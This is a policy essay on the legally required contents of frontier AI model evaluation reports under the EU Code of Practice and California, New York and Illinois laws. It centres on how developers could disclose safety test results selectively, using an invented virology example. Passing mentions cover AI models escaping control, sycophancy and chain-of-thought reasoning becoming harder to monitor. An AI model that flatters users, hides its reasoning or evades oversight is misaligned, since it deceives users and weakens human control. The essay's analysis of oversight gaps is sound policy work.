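# Mandatory Content Requirements for Frontier Model Evaluation Reports

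## Evaluation reports, selective disclosure and the laws that now apply

In a frontier model evaluation report, the developer of one of the most capable AI models describes how it tested the model for severe risks and what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. The European Union and California now require developers to report, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. These rules specify some of what a report must contain and leave the rest to the developer. A company that complies in full may therefore still be able to practise selective disclosure, which means reporting favourable results and leaving out others that would change a reader's judgement.

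### Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Dangerous capability evaluations test for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Others are human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as a search engine. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to behave harmfully.

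Developers usually publish the results in a system card, or model card, released with the model. It covers basic details of the model, its performance on ordinary tasks, the safety tests and the developer's conclusions about risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, found little consistency in how much detail these documents give. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, but changed the questions from multiple-choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that outsiders could no longer interpret the score from the published benchmark alone.

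A model's score depends heavily on how the developer ran the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, more computing time or further training. A hurried test with too little elicitation can produce a low score from a capable model. Safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters, also lower scores, because a refusal normally earns no marks. To measure the underlying ability, developers can test a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals.

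Lawyers call a statement a half-truth if it is literally true but misleads because of what it omits. In an invented example, a company writes in its system card that it gave a new model 200 questions about laboratory work with viruses, that the model answered 31 percent correctly against 54 percent for human experts, and that outside specialists reviewed the test plan. All of this is true, and a reader will conclude that the model knows less virology than an expert. But the company ran the test with safeguards on, and the model refused 110 of the questions. The company counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model answered 62 of the other 90 questions correctly. The company had also tested a helpful-only version with a search tool and several attempts per question. That version scored 71 percent, and the outside specialists never saw the result. The system card gives readers no reason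 to suspect that anyone who gets around the refusals will have something close to the stronger model.

### Why developers might report selectively

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid unfavourable results. Most large developers have a safety framework, a standing document on how they assess and manage severe risks. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to add safeguards or postpone a release under its own framework while competitors go ahead. Omissions can also be less deliberate. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules. The in-house teams and outside evaluators who do the testing often have little time, which makes errors and misjudgements more likely. A busy team will probably also find it easier to leave out an awkward result than to investigate it.

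Some omissions are sensible, since details such as exactly which biological questions a model answered well could help somebody misuse it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer keep such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. But a reader who has only the public report cannot tell whether the developer left something out for safety or because the omission suited the developer.

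For the same reason, it is hard to establish how often developers leave out unwelcome safety results. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research on developers reporting results only from models with safeguards already applied, a practice that resembles the invented example. They also note that in tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark and compared their own scores with rivals' outdated ones. They say these last two habits might spread to safety testing. Their examples from other industries are more serious. Volkswagen manipulated diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

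### From voluntary commitments to law

At first, developers reported on safety testing because they had promised to. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish how they manage severe risks and to hold back models whose risks they judged unacceptable. No authority could enforce these promises, and companies kept them unevenly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, international and company frameworks by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

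California's legislature had by then tried to go much further. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

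The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, provides that detail, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Signatories must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations.

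After his veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency as a foundation for policy. Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, followed that advice. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature justified the bill by stating that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them were "providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

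The legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it, and the same Assembly committee listed the changes in its analysis of the final version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the fullest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and exempted false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also moved risk assessments of models in internal use out of public reports and into confidential summaries for a state office. The committee wrote that the final bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they choose the method. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed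 it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) quotes his office calling it "first-in-the-nation" frontier AI safety legislation. It took effect in January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than California's SB 53 but ended up close to it. One early version would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models in the state, and another provision would have required outside evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would change it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement,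 Senate bill S. 8828, repealed the 2025 text and substituted an article whose definitions follow SB 53 nearly word for word. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California and New York had taken out. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check their compliance, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a US state AI law. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

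Congress could still displace all three state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would impose similar duties on frontier developers and override state laws on AI development for three years.

### Which developers the laws cover

The three states use the same two tests. The first is whether the model is a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model that a developer trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). This figure is the total for all of training, not the speed of the computers. The threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which most state bills have since used as their reference point.

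The other test is the company's revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in a transparency report, the public document that the states require when a frontier model is deployed. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only a much shorter report, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

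The states count more than the original training run. The total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model makes attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the better ones.) Take a developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on original training and a further 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

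8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The two stages together exceed 10^26, although neither does alone, so the finished model is a frontier model in all three states. If the developer had stopped after the first stage, the model would have reached only 80 percent of the threshold. In California and New York, however, a frontier developer is anyone who has begun to train such a model and intends to use that much computing power, so a developer that planned both stages is covered from the start of the first, before the total passes the threshold.

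The European Union's AI Act would have covered the same model much earlier. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The example model uses eight times the EU figure in its first stage. The AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, which California's law doesn't allow. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, beginning by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Newsom's objection to the bill he vetoed, about small and dangerous models, therefore also seems to apply to the law he signed.

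The number of models this difference affects is uncertain. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. The law probably covers more companies than that, because the count rests on outside estimates of models already released, while the statute also applies to developers with a large enough training run under way.

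### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

The laws differ at least as much over which dangers a developer has to assess. State laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight. Risks from information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form do not count.

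Each of these conditions narrows what a report has to cover. If a model helped thousands of unconnected fraudsters steal $2 billion in total, there would be no single incident, and so no catastrophic risk in the statutory sense. The list includes expert help to a human weapon-maker, but it includes a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a test showing that a model makes skilled human hackers far more effective could therefore fall outside the definition, even if that help made enormous attacks possible.

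The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader and vaguer. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar figure. The Code of Practice covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and CSIS notes that it adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. A developer whose tests showed that its model was unusually good at manipulating voters would have to assess that risk under the Code, but would not have to mention the result in a California transparency report.

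## What the EU Code of Practice requires in a Model Report

The European Union regulates the contents of evaluation reports in much more detail than the US states do, but most of its requirements apply to a document that the public does not see. A company that signs the Code of Practice promises to give the AI Office all relevant test results and to explain how it obtained them. In some cases, it must also publish a summary.

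### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act does not mention Model Reports, but it requires providers to evaluate models and reduce their risks (Article 55) and to document this work (Article 53 and Annex XI). Section 2 of the annex, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Under these rules alone, a provider could record an alarming evaluation result and not have to share it unless the AI Office asked.

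The Code requires a company to deliver a Model Report without being asked. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter, according to a statement by those experts that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Commitment 7 covers Model Reports. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains that the Annex XI file remains a separate duty under Measure 10.1. The AI Office can therefore still ask for more detail after reading a report.

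A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. In its guidelines on these obligations, the European Commission (2025) committed to focus on monitoring that adherence, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments a company has carried out. But adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's opening objectives. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company can withdraw its signature at any time, although it would then have to demonstrate compliance another way.

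A provider that does not sign the Code has a less certain way of proving that it has met its legal duties. The guidelines call on it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will understand less about how the provider works. In the policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) therefore expects the Code to serve as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory that gave the AI Office no results from a helpful-only model would have to explain why its approach was adequate without them, but it would not have broken a specific promise to supply them.

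### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the timetable for enforcing these obligations. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems and did not affect the Commission's new powers over model providers, which began on August 2, 2026. The obligations had already applied to newly released models for a year. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

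The Code's text dates from July 2025, and the AI Office plans to review it at least every two years. The Office will invite signatories to sign any new version, so an amendment would not bind them automatically. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* still treated a revised Code as a possible future step. The Commission regards the Code as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. Providers that follow these standards would gain a legal presumption of conformity with the Act, which the Code cannot give. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

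The Commission has also been working out how to apply the existing text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal study of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. In July 2026, signatories and the AI Office met to discuss how to implement particular safety measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. On August 24, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

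### Measure 7.1: the model, its versions and its instructions

Under Measure 7.1, the company gives a "high-level description" of the model's architecture, training method and data, along with its capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do). The company also explains how the model differs from the company's other models, how people have used it and how the company expects them to use it, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models.

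The company then has to describe every version that it will release or use, and how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. For example, a developer that releases a heavily guarded chatbot to the public and a less restricted version to approved biologists could not satisfy Measure 7.1 by describing only the chatbot. This matters because GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk had mostly dealt with standard public release and had given less consistent attention to such trusted access programmes.

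Measure 7.1 also calls for a model specification, a statement of how the company intends the model to behave. It covers the principles the model should follow, how the model should weigh conflicting principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user starts a conversation). The Code does not specify how detailed the principles must be, or which system prompt a company must supply if it uses several with the same model.

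Chan answers both questions by looking to the requirement's purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether the company's safeguards suit the risks. On his reading, a principle must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. A rule against helping people obtain biological weapons, for instance, should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. He would also require the system prompts for all the company's own products. xAI's Grok 4 had one prompt for its chat product and another for outside developers, and only the chat prompt contained an instruction to take a non-partisan view when a user pressed for a partisan answer. If the AI Office saw only the developers' prompt, it would miss a possible safeguard against manipulation. OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs could conflict,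 but Chan thinks a company need only explain the conflicts that matter for systemic risk.

He also suggests how the AI Office could notice omissions. A company that tests its model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, presumably intends the model not to be sycophantic. A company that advertises a model's ability to work alone must have some intention about its autonomy. If the specification omits either subject, the AI Office can ask why. This method works for intentions because companies leave evidence of them in advertisements and other documents, but there may be no such evidence of an unwelcome test result.

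### Measure 7.2: reasons for proceeding

Under Measure 7.2, the company must give a "detailed justification" for considering the systemic risks acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it decided to develop, release or use the model, including any influence from outsiders.

Signatories set their own standard of acceptable risk. Under Measure 4.1, they define risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

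The invented virology company from the introduction shows why the margin is important. Suppose it had set its danger tier at the experts' score of 54 percent. The published score of 31 percent would be 23 points below the tier, which looks comfortable, but the helpful-only version scored 71 percent, 17 points above it. To leave that result out of a Model Report, the company would have to write a detailed defence of a safety margin that its own evidence contradicted.

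Stating the conditions under which a justification would fail also makes selective disclosure harder. The virology company might state that its justification depends on nobody being able to bypass the refusals reliably. If its testers later found a reliable bypass, the company could hardly dismiss the finding as unimportant, and it would have to update the report. However, the company writes the conditions itself, so it may choose vague or unlikely ones. The AI Office would then have to argue that the company had overlooked something reasonably foreseeable.

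### Measure 7.3: risk estimates and test results

Most of the evidence in a Model Report comes under Measure 7.3. The company describes how it identified the risks, how harm could occur, and how it assumed people would use the model. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm and justify the estimate. The estimate can be numerical, but a label such as "moderate" is enough, so two companies could use the same label for very different levels of danger. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model.

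The duty most relevant to selective disclosure is to provide "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The company must also describe the tests and tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines (the scores people get on the same test). Measure 7.3 does not itself require a company to recruit people to obtain a baseline.

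Suppose a developer runs a hacking test with four combinations of prompts and tools, and the model scores 22, 35, 48 and 61 percent. If the developer reported only the first score, readers would not know that better elicitation nearly tripled it. Under Measure 7.3, the developer should give the AI Office all four scores and explain the differences between them.

The virology company would likewise have to report the 71 percent. The Code of Practice defines "model" so that it generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. The company could not argue that the helpful-only version was a different model on the grounds that no customer would use it. When describing its scoring, the company would also have to disclose that it had counted 110 refusals as wrong answers. The Code defines "including" as introducing a minimum,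 so the report must also contain any unlisted fact that is relevant to understanding the results of the company's risk assessment.

Several other required items would make it harder for a company to give a misleading account. The company must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe the access and resources its testers had. It must list all its safety measures and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to detect. The company must also describe how it protects the model from theft and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

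These reporting requirements apply only to tests that a company has run. A developer that never built a helpful-only version of its model would have no helpful-only score to disclose. Measure 3.2 partly closes this gap by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. But it may be hard to show that a particular missing test was part of the state of the art.

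### Measures 7.4 and 7.5: external reports and wider changes in risk

Measure 7.4 requires the company to include any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers. The company must also explain its choice of independent evaluator or justify not using one. It has to include the reports only to the extent that existing confidentiality obligations allow and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, so the terms of a testing contract could affect what the AI Office receives.

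Measure 7.5 requires the report to give the AI Office enough information to understand developments with consequences beyond the model itself, if they are material to how companies assess and reduce risk. For example, a company might discover a much more efficient architecture, which would let other developers build dangerous models sooner. Or it might find that a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, has become harder for people to read, which makes monitoring it less effective. Developers have strong commercial reasons to keep a new architecture secret, so it is hard to imagine this requirement applying to a report written for the public.

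### How much "relevant", "high-level" and "detailed" leave open

The Code's glossary defines none of these words. "Relevant" matters most because it limits the duty to report "all results". The phrasing somewhat favours disclosure. It covers results that are relevant, so a company's sincere belief that a test was unimportant would not be enough to justify omitting its results. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

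The company still makes the first selection, and the AI Office cannot see what it has left out. Suppose the virology company's search tool crashed during part of the helpful-only test, and the model scored 71 percent. The company might discard the score as unreliable. But the crashes probably lowered the score, which would suggest that the model's true ability is even higher and make the result more worrying. A similar question arises when a half-trained model gets an alarming score and the finished version scores lower. The Code calls for lighter evaluations throughout development, but it does not specify which of these results belong in the Model Report.

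The justification for proceeding must be detailed, but Measure 7.3 requires only "descriptions" of how the company conducted its tests. The "detailed description" of evaluations, with results and strategies, belongs in the Measure 10.1 file, which the AI Office has to request. A company could therefore submit a Model Report with a long argument for safety and a fairly brief account of the evidence, and the AI Office would get the rest only if it realised that something was missing and asked for it.

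The Code's recitals make the level of detail in reporting proportionate to the systemic risk, but the company establishes the size of that risk in the same report. A developer that has underestimated the risk can therefore conclude in good faith that a short report is enough. Smaller companies may reduce the detail further to suit their capacity.

Chan's argument from purpose could limit this discretion. If a Model Report exists so that the AI Office can judge the company's safeguards, a result is relevant whenever it could change that judgement, and a description is detailed enough when an official can tell what the score means. This seems the most natural reading, but it is an interpretation from a policy brief that is explicitly not legal advice, and the AI Office does not have to adopt it. GovAI concluded that the existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how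 they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Providers' methods, baselines and formats differ so much that their evaluations are difficult to compare. GovAI's recommendations include a standard format for stating how much a model helps people with biological work.

Developers' earlier choices also affect the results they report. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and argues that no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly too strong for signatories, because Measure 7.2 covers the decision to proceed and Measure 10.1 obliges them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and why they chose certain methods. But they have to produce those records only on request, so a Model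 Report could state that testing found no serious danger without explaining why the company stopped testing when it did.

### Delivery to the AI Office

Measure 7.7 requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may redact the report only if national security laws require it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, signatories submit their reports through EU SEND, a secure platform that non-signatories also use to explain how they intend to comply.

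The report is due when the model is released, so the AI Office may have no time to read it before customers can use the model. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve a release. A company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly supplies an interim report.

The interim report needs to contain only the material from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, meaning the developer's reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. The test results under Measure 7.3 can come later. For three weeks after a release, the AI Office might therefore have the developer's argument that a model is safe without most of the evidence for it. An official who distrusted the argument could refuse the delay or ask for the results. Otherwise, a model that gives dangerous help from its first day could do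 so for three weeks before the Office receives that evidence.

### The public summary

The public gets much less than the full Model Report. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

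For the virology company, the two documents would differ as follows.

| Information | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary under Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 31 percent with safeguards on | Yes | A high-level description of the risk results is enough |
| 110 refusals counted as wrong answers | Yes, in the account of scoring | No specific duty |
| Score of 71 percent for the helpful-only version | Yes | No specific duty |
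| Examples of questions and answers | At least five random samples from the test | No specific duty |
| Conditions under which the justification would fail | Yes | No specific duty |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |

Measure 10.2 does not require a company to publish a result merely because it appears in the Model Report. A summary that called the overall biological risk "moderate" and described the refusals and filters might comply. The company could then publish the half-truth from the introduction in its system card, while the AI Office held the figure needed to correct it.

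The Code also does not settle when publication is necessary, or who decides. A developer could argue that publication is never strictly necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risks itself. That reading is hard to accept because it would leave Measure 10.2 with almost no effect. An outside biologist could argue that publication is necessary whenever independent experts might find a mistake that the company and the AI Office had missed.

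### Confidential reporting and publication

There are good reasons to give a regulator more information than the public. A full report contains test answers that could help somebody misuse a model, an account of the company's security measures that would help a thief, and six-month development plans that are valuable to competitors. Signing the Code is voluntary, and fewer companies would probably have signed if it had required them to publish all this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed.

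Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The AI Office prefers to assess compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" with companies rather than through its formal powers, and Article 78 of the Act requires it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A safety team may describe an awkward result more frankly if it expects questions from a specialist rather than press coverage. But a company that fears a fine or a forced withdrawal has reasons to be guarded with the regulator too.

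A confidential system depends heavily on the regulator's ability to assess the reports it receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget appeared inadequate for enforcement. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small office may have to assess long technical reports on biology, hacking and manipulation from several companies, sometimes within weeks of each other. Publication would let university researchers and rival developers look for errors too.

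Publishing Model Reports would also let the public judge the AI Office. Without publication, outsiders would have no way of knowing if a report contained an alarming result and officials did nothing. People outside the EU are in an even weaker position, because they face the same risks from a model but the AI Office does not answer to them.

The arguments for secrecy apply much more strongly to exact questions, model answers and security arrangements than to the rest of a report. An overall score, the number of refusals and a statement of whether safeguards were on during the test would rarely help an attacker much, although a high score might show that a model was worth attacking. These facts would also have corrected the virology company's system card. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, which would make those choices visible without requiring developers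 to make them in any particular way. The AI Office could also encourage disclosure without amending the Code, by issuing guidance that publication is "necessary" when a developer's public safety claims would mislead readers if the result were left out.

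## What California, New York and Illinois require in a transparency report

California, New York and Illinois require a short transparency report that anyone can read. The EU Code of Practice requires a much longer and more detailed report, which only a regulator reads in full. California's list of required contents has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word.

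### California's two lists

The list is in subdivision (c) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 added. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report containing:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
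- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these items concerns safety testing. A start-up with $450 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold, discover that the model is very good at helping people make nerve agents, and satisfy this clause by publishing only basic product information. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply, but the start-up would not have to mention such risk at all.

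A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model, "conducted pursuant to" its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model

The developer can put all of this in a larger document, and the section gives system cards and model cards as examples. Major developers were already publishing system cards, so they do not need to write a second document as long as the card contains the required information. The developer does not have to label that information, so a reader of a very long card may struggle to tell which tests the company regards as its legally required assessments.

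The section also states that a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in its disclosures, so it is hard to argue that a report breaks the law just because competitors publish more.

### What counts as a summary

The statute does not define "summaries". It sets no minimum number of tests and does not require the developer to give scores, describe its methods or compare the model with human experts. A company could publish 40 pages on biological risk with a table of scores for each test, or it could write only that it had assessed biological risk under its framework and found the model below its danger threshold. The shorter version still summarises an assessment and its result, so the company could reasonably claim to have complied.

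A developer also does not have to report how uncertain a result is. Suppose a model answers 45 of 90 questions correctly, a score of 50 percent. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer might have asked, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90), or about 5.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true scores that fit the result, therefore runs from about 40 to 60 percent. If the developer has set its danger threshold at 54 percent, this test cannot establish whether the model's true score is above or below it. The developer could still report that the model scored below the threshold, without mentioning that the test had only 90 questions.

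The item on third parties also requires little detail. The invented virology company could fairly summarize the extent of outside specialists' involvement by writing that they had reviewed its test plan. No separate item covers what those specialists were allowed to see or whether they agreed with the company's conclusions. But if the framework made an outside evaluator's test part of the company's own risk assessment, the test's result would probably belong in the summary of results.

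### Why the developer's framework matters so much

The words "conducted pursuant to" limit the report to assessments the developer carried out under its own framework. California requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Four relate directly to test results: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it applies safeguards in response, how it reviews both before deciding to deploy, and how it uses third parties. The other six are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety incidents, internal governance and risks from internal use.

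The developer decides what to write under each topic. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that handled the bill, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them.

The virology company's report would depend heavily on how its framework is worded. If the framework promises to test a helpful-only version of every new model, with tools and repeated attempts, and to compare the score with that of human experts, the 71 percent is a result of an assessment under the framework, and a summary of results that left it out would be hard to defend. If the framework promises only to "assess biological capabilities using suitable evaluations", the company can call the test with safeguards on its official assessment, report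 the 31 percent, and treat the 71 percent as internal research.

A regulator could object to the second approach. The framework must cover thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a test that counts refusals as wrong answers does not really measure capabilities. The argument seems good, but it depends on one word in a clause about the framework, and no court has considered it.

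The framework constrains a developer that has made specific promises, because the developer must comply with what it has published. It can change those promises, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, not from the next release, so a company could drop an awkward test, release a model a week later with a report that omits it, and publish the new framework two weeks after that. Readers who compared the two versions of the framework would then see what had happened.

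### New York's version

Section 1421 of New York's amended RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same seven descriptive items and four summaries, and it also allows a developer to use a system card. It leaves out California's sentence about encouraging best practices. This probably changes little, since omitting an encouragement does not create a duty, but it does leave developers without that sentence to quote in their defence.

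The more useful difference is in the framework, where California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics and New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This wording does not apply to the transparency report itself, but it could affect the report, which covers assessments conducted under the framework. If the virology company had to explain in detail how it assesses its thresholds, the phrase "suitable evaluations" would look inadequate, and a fuller description would give readers a list of promised tests to compare with the report.

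In its findings, the New York legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary to give the government and the public accurate information. Legislative findings do not impose duties by themselves, and the sections that do impose them require less. They make disclosure mandatory but standardise only the headings. The act contains no common template, test or unit of measurement, so two developers could describe the same level of biological risk in ways that nobody could compare.

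New York could close this gap without passing another law. Section 1429 authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules to implement the act. The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would facilitate safety and transparency. The examples given are information after a safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and delivery of frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. California's section 22757.12 contains no comparable power to add to a report's contents.

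The scope of this power is uncertain. A developer could argue that "consider" only allows the office to study new requirements. But the office hardly needs permission to study requirements, so that reading would make the sentence almost pointless. It would also fit poorly with the sentence's heading, "Rulemaking authority". The office could avoid the dispute by using its general power to implement the act, for example by adopting a rule that a "summary" of results must include the score, the number of questions and whether safeguards were on. The finding about standardised disclosures would help it defend such a rule in court.

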